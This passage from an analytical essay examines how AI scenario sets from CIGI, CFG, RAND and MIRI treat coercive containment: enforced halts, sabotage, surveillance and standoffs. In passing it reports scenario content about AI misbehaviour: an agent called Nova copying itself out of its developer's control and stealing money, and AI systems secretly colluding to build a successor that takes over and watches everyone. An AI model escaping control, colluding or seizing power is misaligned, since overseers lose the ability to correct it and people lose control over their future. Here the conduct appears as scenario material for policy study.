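Members would usually respond first with sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the facility. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the threat was over. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The United States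 and China would review the attack afterwards but could act on the review only if both agreed, so either could probably block action against itself.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack it later if it seemed to be building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, an even stronger option that they leave out of the draft. They recognise that lesser penalties can fail. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear weapons programme despite sanctions.

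### Whether the halt would be coercive

Whether such a halt counts as coercive containment depends largely on who stays outside it. A rough test is whether the danger would return if the coercion stopped for a couple of years. If every government with a serious AI industry joined because its leaders feared superintelligence, most would comply even without the threat of air strikes, and inspections would mainly reassure each government that the others were complying. The halt would then be an agreed pause rather than coercive containment. Scher and colleagues hope for something like this because they think leaders who understood the risks would want to act.

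A capable state might refuse to halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. They are unsure how much longer superintelligence would take, but the danger would clearly be returning, and force or the threat of it would be the main restraint. Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and want military action available as a last resort against governments that wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition.

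Trade controls might be enough to avoid this. MIRI argues that a coalition could deter and detect violations without every country joining, if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing. In a related proposal on the forum LessWrong, eva b suggests that middle powers could use trade restrictions to press other countries, including the superpowers, to join. A halt that relied on export controls alone would be fairly mild, but it would also depend on the research limits working. If home computers became powerful enough to train dangerous models, governments would have to monitor the general public, which Scher and colleagues doubt would be possible and consider morally undesirable.

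It is also unclear whether the halt would keep humanity's options open. Scher and colleagues want it to end once AI can be developed safely, which they think might take decades. One possible condition is a research field with years of success at aligning AI's goals with human ones. But the agreement has no expiry date, and only the United States and China could amend it, by consensus. These terms protect the limits from short-term pressure. They would also let either government keep the halt in place after most scientists thought it unnecessary, unless the other withdrew.

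### Why its authors accept the cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would give up some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and create openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks mainly because many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, while governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power.

Scher and colleagues also think a halt would threaten freedom less than continuing the race. If a company built a superintelligence that it could control, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and little could stop them from holding power permanently. A halt would give societies time to build institutions that could prevent this. They consider monitoring chips and researchers a modest risk by comparison, and think safeguards could reduce it further. They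 note that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. MIRI adds that frightened states might attack each other's AI projects even without an agreement, so inspections and a way to settle disputes could prevent a war.

The two arguments complement each other, since people who doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence have reason to fear extinction, and people who think someone could control it have reason to fear that person. But the comparison with the current path is weaker than Scher and colleagues suggest. Six months earlier, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Scher and Peter Barnett rated the risk of bad lock-in as medium under both a halt and lightly regulated private development, and as high only for a race led by the US government. They did not expect light regulation to last, which may explain the difference.

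The surveillance that a halt requires is probably also increasing. Scher and colleagues focused on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. They warned that if developers trained more dangerous models before a halt, governments would also have to control how people use AI, through more invasive measures. By June 2026, MIRI was reporting that an OpenAI model had solved a very well-known open problem in mathematics. A halt that began now might well need more monitoring than the draft provides for.

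### A successful halt still needs enforcement

Even if a halt is worth the harm it causes, a scenario that presents one as a success still has to describe how governments enforce it. Suppose a set of scenarios includes a world in 2045 in which "an international agreement has stopped dangerous AI development". Under the terms of MIRI's draft, this might be a world where inspectors visit data centres and hardly anyone else notices. It might also be one where American missiles have destroyed two data centres near a large city, dozens of countries can't buy modern chips, and officials are tracking tens of thousands of former AI researchers. Planners would need to train inspectors for the first world, but for the second they would also need to think about retaliation, civilian casualties and how a researcher could appeal against a ban.

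Scher and colleagues are explicit about enforcement. They note that similar agreements often leave the threat of force implicit, and say that spelling it out strengthens deterrence and allows rules against misuse. This is also a good answer to the worry that describing coercion makes it seem normal, because a writer who mentions air strikes can also specify who may order them and when they must stop.

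But a draft agreement sets rules, and a scenario has to describe what happens when people apply them. The draft sets out what members may do to a state that refuses, but it can't establish which states will refuse, whether the strikes will work or what life will be like after twenty years of enforcement. Scenario writers have to choose answers, and under some plausible ones the successful halt becomes a bad but stable outcome.

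## What published AI scenario sets include and leave out

Planners have published scenarios in which threats or force contain a danger from AI. Most are brief, and the fullest covers only about eighteen months. Four scenario sets show how uneven the coverage is.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five futures. About 30 people, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, discussed them at a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published the results in 2026. CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures, and MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four.

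The table shows where each set has a future that passes, or nearly passes, the tests of containment, coercion and persistence.

| Set | Date | Number of futures | Where coercive containment appears | Is its persistence described? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota (CIGI) | 2026 | 5 scenarios | A few sentences on a "stable duopoly", and notes on a plateau imposed by policy. Global tyranny has a full scenario, but without a link to containing a danger | Yes for tyranny, barely for the others |
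| CFG | July 2025 | 5 scenarios with 10 endings | One full ending, "Multipolar world" | Yes, over about 18 months |
| Pavel and colleagues (RAND) | July 2025 | 8 scenarios | One full scenario comes close, "The Corked Bottle" | Briefly |
| MIRI | May 2025 | 4 scenarios | One full scenario, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Left as an open question |

None of these organisations uses the three tests, so the entries are judgements, and another reader could reasonably change some of them. The sample also isn't random. All four sets come from North America or Europe, and the table leaves out the UK government's AI scenarios for 2030, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* and the stories that followed it, and the OECD's 2026 paper on how AI might develop by 2030. The table is therefore poor evidence of how common coercive containment is in AI scenarios generally. The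 four sets are more useful for seeing how planners come to include such a future or end up without it.

### What the selection rules removed

Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined three drivers: how far AI capabilities advance by 2030, whether people can reliably control the systems, and whether one, two or many developers lead. The drivers have five, two and three possible values, which gives 30 combinations. All three describe AI and the organisations that build it. A democracy and a police state could therefore fall under the same combination, with equally capable AI, equally good control over it and the same number of leading developers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also list variables that readers may want to add, including global conflict and the competence of public officials, but not surveillance or repression.

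They then chose five scenarios, mainly for their potential to raise new issues for national security. They preferred extreme futures because they think planners typically neglect such cases. They also kept scenarios in which people control a superintelligence, which they consider highly unlikely but which some companies and policymakers are counting on.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out a relevant future when they simplified their grid. The grid separates a "plateau", in which AI progress levels off before AGI, from a "fast" path, in which it continues. They merged the two because people living through a plateau could not be confident that it would last. They noted one exception, a plateau that governments impose and guarantee, which is a halt and might need a lot of enforcement. They gave it no scenario of its own and mentioned it only in notes to another one.

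CFG chose its drivers by looking for factors that could change major decisions about AI, then keeping nine that were as independent of each other as possible. CFG says it started with 25 but lists only 22: the nine it kept, ten it considered too far back in the chain of causes, such as a public backlash, and three it considered mere consequences, such as job losses. None of the 22 measures surveillance or repression.

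Two of the nine come close, but each gives the same answer for very different outcomes. One is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. The answer is "yes" whether the members enforce it with inspections or with air strikes. The other is whether the safeguards built into AI models and biological design tools are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills more than a million people. If the safeguards fail, the answer is "no" whether the police catch every plotter or the plotters succeed.

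The team then discarded combinations, often by excluding all those that contained a particular pair of values. Each excluded pair removes 128 of the 512 combinations. Two of these exclusions happen to remove ways that coercive containment could arise.

CFG excludes as unrealistic any world in which the United States and China are racing for a decisive advantage but AI cannot yet make AI research at least three times faster. It reasons that governments would not give AI such high priority without gains of that kind. This is a sensible point about how a race might start, but mutual sabotage could later produce the world CFG excluded. Both governments would be spending billions of dollars to win, and neither would have automated its research because each kept wrecking the other's data centres.

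CFG also left out worlds in which anyone can download a very powerful model and no large-scale misuse follows. It says such worlds are not unlikely, but it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable and thought that those with misuse would be more relevant to policymakers. If dangerous models are freely available and nobody causes a disaster with them, something must be stopping people. It might be good vaccines and secure software, or it might be government surveillance of everyone's messages. CFG's rule excludes both possibilities, regardless of which is more likely.

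CFG was trying to shorten a long list, and it does not mention sabotage or surveillance when explaining these rules. The team also recognised that people disagree about what is plausible, and asked outside experts to look for futures it had missed.

RAND's grid is much simpler. Pavel and colleagues combined two possibilities for who leads the development of AGI, one actor or several, with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because someone halts its development. They interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and chose outcomes for their impact rather than their probability. Because a halt is one of the four outcomes, they had to explain how people stop AGI in two of the eight scenarios, and no later filtering could remove those two.

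Pavel and colleagues define this outcome oddly, writing that if AGI development is halted, it has no impact on geopolitics. A war that stopped AGI would have a large impact, and so would decades of inspections. Their own scenarios of a halt involve a treaty crisis and a war, so the scenarios are a better guide to the outcome than the definition.

### Standoffs held in place by threats

CFG added "Multipolar world" after reviewers suggested that governments in an AI arms race might act more cautiously than the team had assumed and settle into a long standoff. The team had originally expected an arms race between states to lead to open conflict. CFG decided that a standoff would call for different policies, so it gave its arms race scenario two endings, one with a war and one without.

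The ending without a war begins in 2028, when Chinese warships surround Taiwan. China threatens to use nuclear weapons unless the United States stops its secret AI programmes, and the two governments agree to pause some of their military AI work. Neither can check that the other is complying. Auditors from Europe and neutral countries move into data centres and chip factories, but both governments still suspect hidden sites. The auditors also struggle to tell commercial use of AI from secret training, so governments impose sweeping restrictions on commercial AI, and markets crash. Cyberattacks and threats of missile strikes recur, and each time both sides back down.

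This passes all three tests if the danger is that one country will use military AI to overpower the other. Threats keep that danger low. Neither government can safely abandon the arrangement, because the other could then pull ahead. The arrangement does serious harm, since people live in fear of war and miss out on much of what AI could do for them. In CFG's account, it grows stronger because the two powers reluctantly give the auditors more authority after every crisis.

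The ending is less convincing as an example of containing loss of control. In its notes on the numbers behind the scenarios, CFG expects the automation of AI research to speed up in this ending after 2027. The standoff could therefore prevent a war while both countries get closer to building systems they can't control. The story also covers only about eighteen months, and it closes with the hope that, after two more years of peace, new chips could record and restrict all training. A planner could use it to prepare for the crisis but would have to invent the following twenty years.

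The war ending, "Hot war", stops even sooner. The United States and China have struck each other's data centres, and the United States has warned that it will treat another such attack as the start of a nuclear war. CFG assumes that the fighting slows the growth of AI training, but the story ends before showing whether the slowdown lasts, which a planner would need to know.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe conditions that could lead to a longer standoff. In "Hypercompetition", two or more companies or governments each control a superintelligence. If two of them are states, neither can be confident of defeating the other without suffering badly itself, so they might settle into a "stable duopoly". Cass-Beggs and da Mota also say that one of the first things people would do with a controlled superintelligence is prevent anyone from creating an uncontrollable one. In combination, two superpowers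 would hold each other off while stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

The paper describes the duopoly in a couple of sentences, suggests that the AI systems might help by advising both sides to live in peace, and then turns to the danger of war. It does not explain how the superpowers would stop other countries, or what life would be like in those countries. Workshop participants often compared this scenario to the Cold War, which lasted more than forty years without a direct war between the superpowers. But most of the risks they listed were ways a standoff could break down, such as a pre-emptive attack by a government that misjudged its rival's strength.

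In the CIGI recommendations, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments consider agreeing in advance on "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", so that an attack on an AI project would be less likely to escalate by accident. They cite a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. None of the five scenarios shows a world in which governments have been sabotaging each other's AI projects for years. The report explains why sabotage might be useful, but it doesn't cover how many power stations would be damaged or whether people would put up with it.

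RAND's "The Corked Bottle" comes closer to describing how its world would operate day to day. *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a RAND newsletter item about the study, introduces it as a future in which the world halts AGI development. But in the full scenario, the leading countries respond to an AI accident that damages critical infrastructure by signing a treaty that restricts AGI and allows international monitoring of data centres. The United States and China then secretly evade the treaty, although it slows them down considerably. Each watches the other for suspicious signs, such as a run of scientific breakthroughs or unusually fast economic growth.

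Pavel and colleagues assume that the restrictions in this scenario keep AGI away from terrorists and other groups outside government, but the restrictions only postpone the danger that one of the great powers will lose control of its own system. The treaty has inspectors, but Pavel and colleagues do not say what happens to a country caught cheating, so it is unclear how much coercion is involved. They describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating even though both would be better off if neither did. They call it stable for the time being but always close to mutual destruction.

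In the other RAND scenario with a halt, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", war stops a single leading developer. War counts as coercion, but it would be a bad but stable outcome only if it also kept AGI from being developed after the first exchange of fire, for example because the fighting continued or nobody could rebuild the chip factories.

MIRI gives threats the most prominent place. One of its four scenarios is a world in which states slow down each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. The other three are a halt, a US government project and lightly regulated private development. Planners have therefore considered containment by threats, though MIRI's researchers do not assume that the threats would work indefinitely, and they ask how states might move from sabotage to a verified agreement.

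Rivalry between the United States and China runs through all four sets. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that researchers have studied the effects of AGI on this rivalry less rigorously than the technology itself. The standoffs above support that argument, because they describe in detail how a crisis could start but include much less about how two hostile governments would manage it year after year.

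### Halts with nobody enforcing them

In the main version of Cass-Beggs and da Mota's "Precarious Precipice" scenario, AI can do many jobs but has run into technical obstacles just short of AGI, and nobody knows whether a breakthrough is coming. In a version they moved to their notes, progress plateaus because governments decide that AGI is too dangerous and manage to ban it everywhere. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think the ban would be hard to maintain, but that if it worked, the resulting plateau could be highly prosperous and much less precarious than one that came about naturally.

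In the main scenario, AI below the level of AGI already brings fast growth and better medicine, and a ban on more powerful systems would not take those away. But the authors judge how good the world would be without describing how governments enforce the ban. The same plateau in AI capabilities could therefore rest on a widely supported treaty or be a bad but stable outcome.

This gap matters because Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. The measures they list include an international agreement that can enforce a moratorium on superintelligence. A Canadian minister could use their "Rogue ASI" scenario to see what might happen if this policy failed, but none of the scenarios would help with the questions that arise if it succeeds, such as whether Canada should support air strikes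 on a country that breaks the ban.

Workshop participants discussing "Rogue ASI" also wondered whether people could stop an uncontrollable AI by destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses. They recognised that this would cause mass starvation and the collapse of society. If it worked, and if survivors or the damage itself prevented anyone from rebuilding, people would have contained the danger by force. The summary of the discussion mentions the idea only as an extreme countermeasure and does not describe what would happen to the survivors afterwards.

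CFG covers international control at greater length in a scenario called "Diplomacy". An AI agent called Nova copies itself out of its developer's control in 2027 and steals about $140,000 before the company shuts it down. The incident alarms governments, and in 2029 the United States and China agree to stop companies from publicly releasing more capable models, but neither bans development inside companies. The scenario then splits into two branches.

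In "Licensed utopia", researchers find a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is deceiving them, and soon learn to prevent such deception. Dozens of countries then sign a treaty under which companies need a licence to build the most advanced systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects them, and the members vote each year on whether to permit more powerful models. This scenario rightly fails the coercion test, because the danger is low mainly as a result of researchers learning to detect and prevent deception.

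CFG's utopia depends on treaty members being able to deal with an outside country that trains a dangerous model, but the scenario doesn't show how they would. In the scenario, a country outside the treaty tries to steal an advanced model by hacking a licensed company and blackmailing two of its researchers. The members respond by suspending new licences and tightening their own security. But the country could instead train a dangerous model of its own without using the new safety methods, and the members would then have to tolerate the country, bribe it or attack it.

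In "Unstable pause", the engineers fail. Companies keep building stronger systems in private, and outside researchers make little progress on safety because the agreement denies them access to the newest models. In 2031, the head of the leading American company tells a newly elected president that wider use of its system would keep the United States ahead of China. The president approves a one-year trial, and China does the same within days.

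This fails the persistence test, since each government could end the pause and wanted to. It also shows why a scenario has to specify the danger. The agreement may well have kept the newest models away from terrorists, but it did nothing to stop companies from losing control of them.

CFG's scenarios include one system of control that works because the technology is safe and another that collapses because neither side is committed to it. None describes a pause that both governments would like to escape but can't, because inspectors are everywhere and cheating is severely punished. "Multipolar world" comes closest, because governments restrict commercial AI heavily, but that scenario grows out of an arms race and the two powers pause only some of their military programmes. A government considering a halt might well end up with such a pause, particularly if safety research goes badly and fear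 of superintelligence keeps growing.

### Rule by a single power

Global tyranny gets much fuller treatment. In the CIGI scenario "Hyperpower", one company or government builds the only controllable superintelligence and uses it to hold back all its competitors. A small faction could then take control of it, crush its opponents and impose its values on future generations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say this tyranny could be permanent because the ruler's AI keeps any rival from becoming strong enough to resist.

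This easily passes the tests of coercion and persistence. It would probably pass the containment test as well, because a ruler who prevents all rival AI projects also stops them from producing an uncontrollable superintelligence. "Hypercompetition" comes close to making this point, since people in that scenario use controlled superintelligence to prevent an uncontrollable one. "Hyperpower" describes the suppression of rivals only as a way to stay in power.

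The missing connection could affect policy. The recommendations for "Hyperpower" include measures to stop one faction or company from gaining sole control of superintelligence, and some workshop participants wanted to spread control across several sites. One participant observed that the riskiest scenarios had the fewest people controlling superintelligence. That is a good reason to oppose a monopoly, but if the monopoly is also preventing careless developers from building uncontrollable systems, governments would need another way to stop those developers before breaking it up.

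Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest an alternative that relies partly on threats. Several military powers could jointly control one superintelligence through an international organisation, and each would threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize it. They offer this as protection against tyranny, since a constitution alone might not restrain someone who controlled both the army and the most powerful AI. The arrangement would use coercion to contain a danger, but it would not be a bad outcome unless it caused great harm. Threats of nuclear retaliation could cause such harm if one member misread another's intentions.

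RAND's "The New '90s" has a similar structure but a much happier tone. AI turns out to be better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of its development. Export controls and strict security help keep other countries more than a year behind. The United States then decides who may use the most advanced AI and how to share its benefits. One country keeps a dangerous technology from spreading by denying it to everyone else, although Pavel and colleagues don't describe it using force to do so.

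Whether a scenario counts as a bad outcome depends on whose losses the planners count. Pavel and colleagues sort their scenarios by how AGI changes the power of the United States and its adversaries. This suits a report to American policymakers, but their grid leaves out the interests of others, such as a Brazilian hospital that can't get access to the best medical AI. The Ottawa workshop had a similar slant. Participants who discussed a superintelligence controlled by China identified no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could possibly happen. Several expected less harm from an American one because the United States was Canada's ally. Planners in Beijing might well reverse these judgements, which is a good reason for caution about conclusions drawn only from Western sets.

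In "Authoritarian Advantage", another of the RAND scenarios, China is in the lead, and AI surveillance helps authoritarian rulers control information and repress dissidents with almost perfect accuracy. Most of this is simply tyranny, but Pavel and colleagues also suggest that such regimes benefit from AGI because central control helps them limit the harm from introducing it quickly. This nearly describes coercive containment, but the scenario doesn't say which harms the government prevents or how. For example, the government might monitor everything people ask AI in order to stop them from using it to design weapons. The scenario instead moves on to China's growing influence abroad and unrest in the United States.

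### Surveillance after an attack

CIGI and CFG give the least coverage to the route in which a frightened government watches everyone to stop a few people from causing a catastrophe with AI. CFG twice writes a plausible beginning for this story but then continues it differently.

In "Decentralised mayhem", a company releases a powerful AI agent that anyone can download, and researchers find a way to remove its safeguards. Criminals use it to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. The EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers, and the United States, the EU and China ban the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2029, society has reached what CFG calls a new digital equilibrium, in which people rely on constant vigilance more than trust.

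CFG describes an equilibrium maintained by emergency police powers but says little about what the police do. Small businesses protect themselves mainly by paying AI companies for defensive software, and governments invest in better security and teach people to recognise scams. Most of these defences would remain if the police lost their emergency powers for a couple of years, so the ending probably fails the coercion test. It is a believable picture of a world that has adapted to a danger at considerable expense, and a counterexample to the idea that planners imagine only triumph or disaster.

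The motive for surveillance is stronger in CFG's "Take-off" scenario. Terrorists use a freely available AI model to design a virus to harm particular ethnic groups, and release it at an international airport. Intelligence agencies have picked up warning signs with help from their own AI systems, so airlines cancel flights just in time. A strict national lockdown stops the virus from spreading, but a few travellers die. The public is furious. Copies of the model remain in circulation, so another group could try the same thing.

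Governments respond by cracking down on biology laboratories, testing wastewater for viruses, speeding up vaccine development and requiring ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings. These measures are sensible and might make it unnecessary to monitor everyone. But intelligence agencies also help prevent a massacre in the scenario. After that success, at least one minister would probably ask for more intelligence gathering, such as permanent access to people's conversations with AI. CFG doesn't discuss whether governments make such a request or why they refuse it, and the scenario moves on to robot factories and mass automation.

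One ending to "Take-off", called "Loss of control", includes total surveillance, run by an AI system rather than by people. Several AI systems secretly agree to build a successor called Descendent, which takes over the world, watches everyone and suppresses all resistance. A shrinking human population lives comfortably in protected zones but can't leave. This arrangement is still in place in 2196, more than 160 years later. By the definitions used here it is a loss of control, even if Descendent prevents smaller dangers. In CFG's scenarios, only an AI system builds a society that surveillance holds in place for generations.

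### Shared advisers

The four sets have overlapping contributors and reviewers, so they are not independent judgements about which futures deserve attention. The 20 experts who reviewed CFG's drafts included Cass-Beggs and da Mota; Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for supporting their study; and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who worked on the OECD's 2026 paper, also contributed to CFG's project. CFG met regularly with other scenario writers in an informal network set up by Convergence Analysis, where they criticised each other's work.

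This helped CFG find at least one future it had missed. But people who read the same drafts and attend the same meetings may also share assumptions. If they do, the fact that they leave out a future is weaker evidence that it is unimportant. If several of them leave out a surveillance state that prevents terrorism, each may have considered and rejected it independently, or it may never have come up.

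The choice of experts could have a similar effect. CFG mentions expertise in AI forecasting, Chinese AI governance, US national security and biological risks, and accepts that it may have underrepresented some perspectives. Pavel and colleagues warn that they mostly interviewed AI experts, so their scenarios may share those experts' blind spots. People who study policing or authoritarian rule might have questioned how the scenarios treat surveillance, just as CFG's reviewers questioned its assumption that an arms race would end in war.

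## Whether scenario methods themselves filter these outcomes out

CFG's filtering rules removed some routes to coercive containment, apparently by accident. Other teams could also accidentally exclude these futures, because they discard possibilities at every step of building a scenario set.

### Sixteen futures cut to four

Suppose a team worried that people will lose control of a powerful AI system chooses three yes-or-no drivers: whether AI progress is fast, whether the United States and China cooperate, and whether the danger stays low. These give eight possible futures. Adding a fourth driver, whether order is kept by force, doubles the number to sixteen.

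| AI progress | United States and China | Danger | Order kept without force | Order kept by force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Cooperate | Low | Shared safety research keeps up with new systems | The two powers bomb any laboratory that refuses inspectors |
| Fast | Cooperate | High | A friendly treaty is too weak to stop careless companies | Police raid dozens of companies but miss the one that matters |
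| Fast | Compete | Low | Engineers on each side make their own systems safe | Each army runs its country's laboratories and jails engineers who cut corners |
| Fast | Compete | High | Companies race until one loses control | Two police states race until one loses control |
| Slow | Cooperate | Low | Nearly everyone supports a pause | Governments monitor every computer to enforce a pause |
| Slow | Cooperate | High | Companies quietly ignore a pause | Governments watch the public while their own secret project goes wrong |
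| Slow | Compete | Low | Technical obstacles hold up both sides | Each side keeps wrecking the other's data centres |
| Slow | Compete | High | Both sides take years to build unsafe systems | Sabotage disables the safety controls at a data centre |

Coercive containment appears four times, in the last column of the low-danger rows. With only three drivers, the team would have treated the two futures in each row as one. A writer assigned "slow, compete, low" might have described technical obstacles without noticing that sabotage would fit just as well.

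The team then has to cut sixteen futures to four. It might keep the successful safety research, the corporate race that ends in disaster, the popular pause and the technical obstacles. This selection leaves out everything in the last column, yet it is a good set by the usual standards because the four futures differ clearly from one another and include both answers to each of the first three questions.

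Cutting the list doesn't have to eliminate coercive containment. A team that drew four of the sixteen futures at random would miss all four cases of it only about 27% of the time (495 of 1,820 possible draws). Real grids are larger and messier, but the same reasoning applies. If scenario sets keep missing these futures, the drivers or the way people choose scenarios probably contribute, in addition to the small number of scenarios.

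The team could also pick two drivers as axes and write one story for each quadrant. Four drivers form six pairs, and only the pair of danger and force guarantees coercive containment its own quadrant. With any other pair, coercive containment shares its quadrants with other futures, and the writers decide which future to describe.

Missing drivers are the easiest explanation to check for AI exercises, because teams often publish their lists of drivers. Neither CFG's list nor Cass-Beggs and da Mota's includes a driver for surveillance or repression. A writer can still add coercion to a scenario later, but only if someone happens to think of it.

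A RAND review of AGI forecasts has a similar gap. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) identify three questions that divide forecasters: whether present methods can reach AGI, how quickly AGI would then change the economy, and how quickly AI would improve beyond human level. None of these is about who holds power or how they keep it. Sarma and colleagues also recognise that technical limits, tight credit, public backlash or regulation could stall AI progress for a long time, but they do not develop that possibility, which would include an enforced halt.

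These choices are reasonable for forecasting when AGI will arrive, but they become a problem when planners use the same questions to describe what society might look like afterwards. Planners who ask AI models for help may also get similar lists from them. Language models drafted most of the RAND review, and Sarma and colleagues say they watched for blind spots that the models might share.

### Consistency checks and mixed worlds

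Even if a team includes a driver for force, coercive containment must still pass the pairwise consistency check. A world can be safe from AI but unfree without contradiction, but a team might believe that safety depends on trust between governments, companies and the public, and that trust depends on free institutions. It could then mark "danger low" and "order kept by force" as incompatible. Excluding any pair removes four of the sixteen futures in the toy grid, and excluding this one removes every case of coercive containment.

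A less strict version of the check can have a similar effect. Some teams score how well each pair of values fits together, often from −2 to 2, and favour the futures with the highest totals. Suppose the toy team regards slow progress, cooperation, low danger and the absence of force as hopeful, and the opposite answers as worrying. It uses a cruder scale, scoring a pair +1 if both answers are of the same kind and −1 if they differ.

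Each future contains six pairs of answers. The entirely hopeful future and the entirely worrying one both score 6. The eight futures in which one answer differs from the other three score 0, and the six with two hopeful and two worrying answers score −2. Two of the four cases of coercive containment score 0, and the other two, including mutual sabotage, score −2. A team that chose scenarios from the top of this ranking would start with a utopia and a catastrophe.

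People may do something similar without a scale, though no careful team would score pairs this mechanically. A world where the police are brutal and the laboratories are safe is harder to explain than one where everything goes well or everything goes badly, and someone in the meeting will probably object that the combination is inconsistent.

Postma and Liebl (2005), in *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?*, raise a related objection to the business method that grew out of Shell's work. They argue that the method has difficulty with trends nobody thought of beforehand and trends that occur alongside their opposites, and that the requirement for scenarios to be causal and consistent may be part of the reason. They suggest alternatives, including deliberately "inconsistent scenarios", and want planners to treat a "paradoxical trend" as one of the forces shaping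 the future. An AI example might be a country where anyone can consult an excellent AI doctor or lawyer, while the police use the same technology to read everyone's messages.

This is an argument about method from business planning, not an experimental result, and applying it to AI is plausible but untested. It also doesn't explain the omissions in CFG's or Cass-Beggs and da Mota's sets well, because a team can't discard the pair "safe but unfree" if none of its drivers measures freedom. A useful experiment would give several groups the same AI drivers, including one for force, and ask only some of them to check for consistency. If the groups that ran the check kept fewer mixed futures, researchers could ask them why.

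Dropping the check entirely would be a mistake because, in a larger grid, it rules out impossible combinations, such as rapid growth in AI training after a war has destroyed every chip factory. The check goes wrong when a team excludes a pair because it is unfamiliar rather than impossible.

### Good, bad and middling futures

Many people find it natural to sort futures into a good one, a bad one and one in between. Coercive containment fits this scheme badly because it succeeds at one important thing and fails at another. If planners class it as bad, they will usually choose extinction as the bad scenario instead. If they class it as middling, it may become a story about a country coping imperfectly that leaves out the people in prison.

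Jim Dator, a futurist at the University of Hawaii, instead sorted images of the future into four general kinds: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. In a disciplined future, people restrain themselves or one another for the sake of some overriding value, often because they fear collapse. Dator did not rank the four from best to worst. A team that uses his system has to write about both discipline and collapse, so it doesn't drop the disciplined future merely because collapse is worse.

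The discipline scenario in Dator's system need not involve much coercion. Wartime rationing can be popular, and monks choose to live under strict rules. A team writing AI scenarios could use a pause in development that nearly everyone supports as its discipline scenario and still leave out a surveillance state. Dator's system makes that omission less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In the 1990s, the Global Scenario Group, an international team that studied sustainable development, came closer to describing coercive containment in a scenario called "Fortress World". In it, as poverty and environmental damage threaten to cause general collapse, powerful groups retreat into protected enclaves, take control of important resources and hold down the impoverished majority by force. The group thought this arrangement might eventually destroy itself but could last for decades. The danger it names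 has nothing to do with AI, but the scenario otherwise has all the features of a bad but stable outcome.

The group put "Fortress World" in a class called "Barbarization", together with a scenario in which order breaks down. This may have made "Fortress World" easier to overlook. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, names "Barbarization" as a prominent example of catastrophic futures, which it says typically involve large-scale collapse and in many cases lead to chaos within a decade or two. The panel analysed such futures only where they supplied figures for emissions. The report therefore counted the whole class as catastrophic, even though the rulers in "Fortress World" use force to prevent a general collapse.

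The panel's sensible reason was that people living through a catastrophe would have more immediate problems than greenhouse gases. It was also open about what it left out. For its 2000 emissions scenarios, it reviewed more than 400 published scenarios and used six computer models to produce 40 of its own, in four families. According to the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios*, it excluded only outlying "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios.

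The IPCC's *Working Group III* explains that the writers chose an even number of scenario families so that readers would not take one of them for the central or most likely case. But this choice does not bring back a future that the writers have already excluded as a disaster.

The climate work shows that a large and careful exercise can leave out grim futures, and "Fortress World" shows that planners can choose to include one. Neither proves that AI planners make the same choices. Disasters also differ from coercive containment, and the panel excluded them because they were outliers, not because they were morally mixed.

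Some evidence concerns AI itself, though it comes from manifestos. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three texts: one from MIRI about the danger of extinction, one by the investor Marc Andreessen in favour of faster technological progress, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) that concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. They compared how the texts describe the future, the social order, the role of technology and people's power to change course. They argue that all three kinds of story present the path of AI as largely fixed, which narrows policy debate to extreme scenarios.

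Three texts are a very small sample, and a manifesto is more likely than a planning document to take an extreme position. But the comparison suggests why people who fear extinction and critics of present-day AI might both overlook coercive containment. The first group tends to see central control as a remedy, and the second tends to see surveillance as a harm. A planner writing about coercive containment has to recognize both the remedy and the harm, as MIRI's researchers did when they drafted their proposal for a halt.

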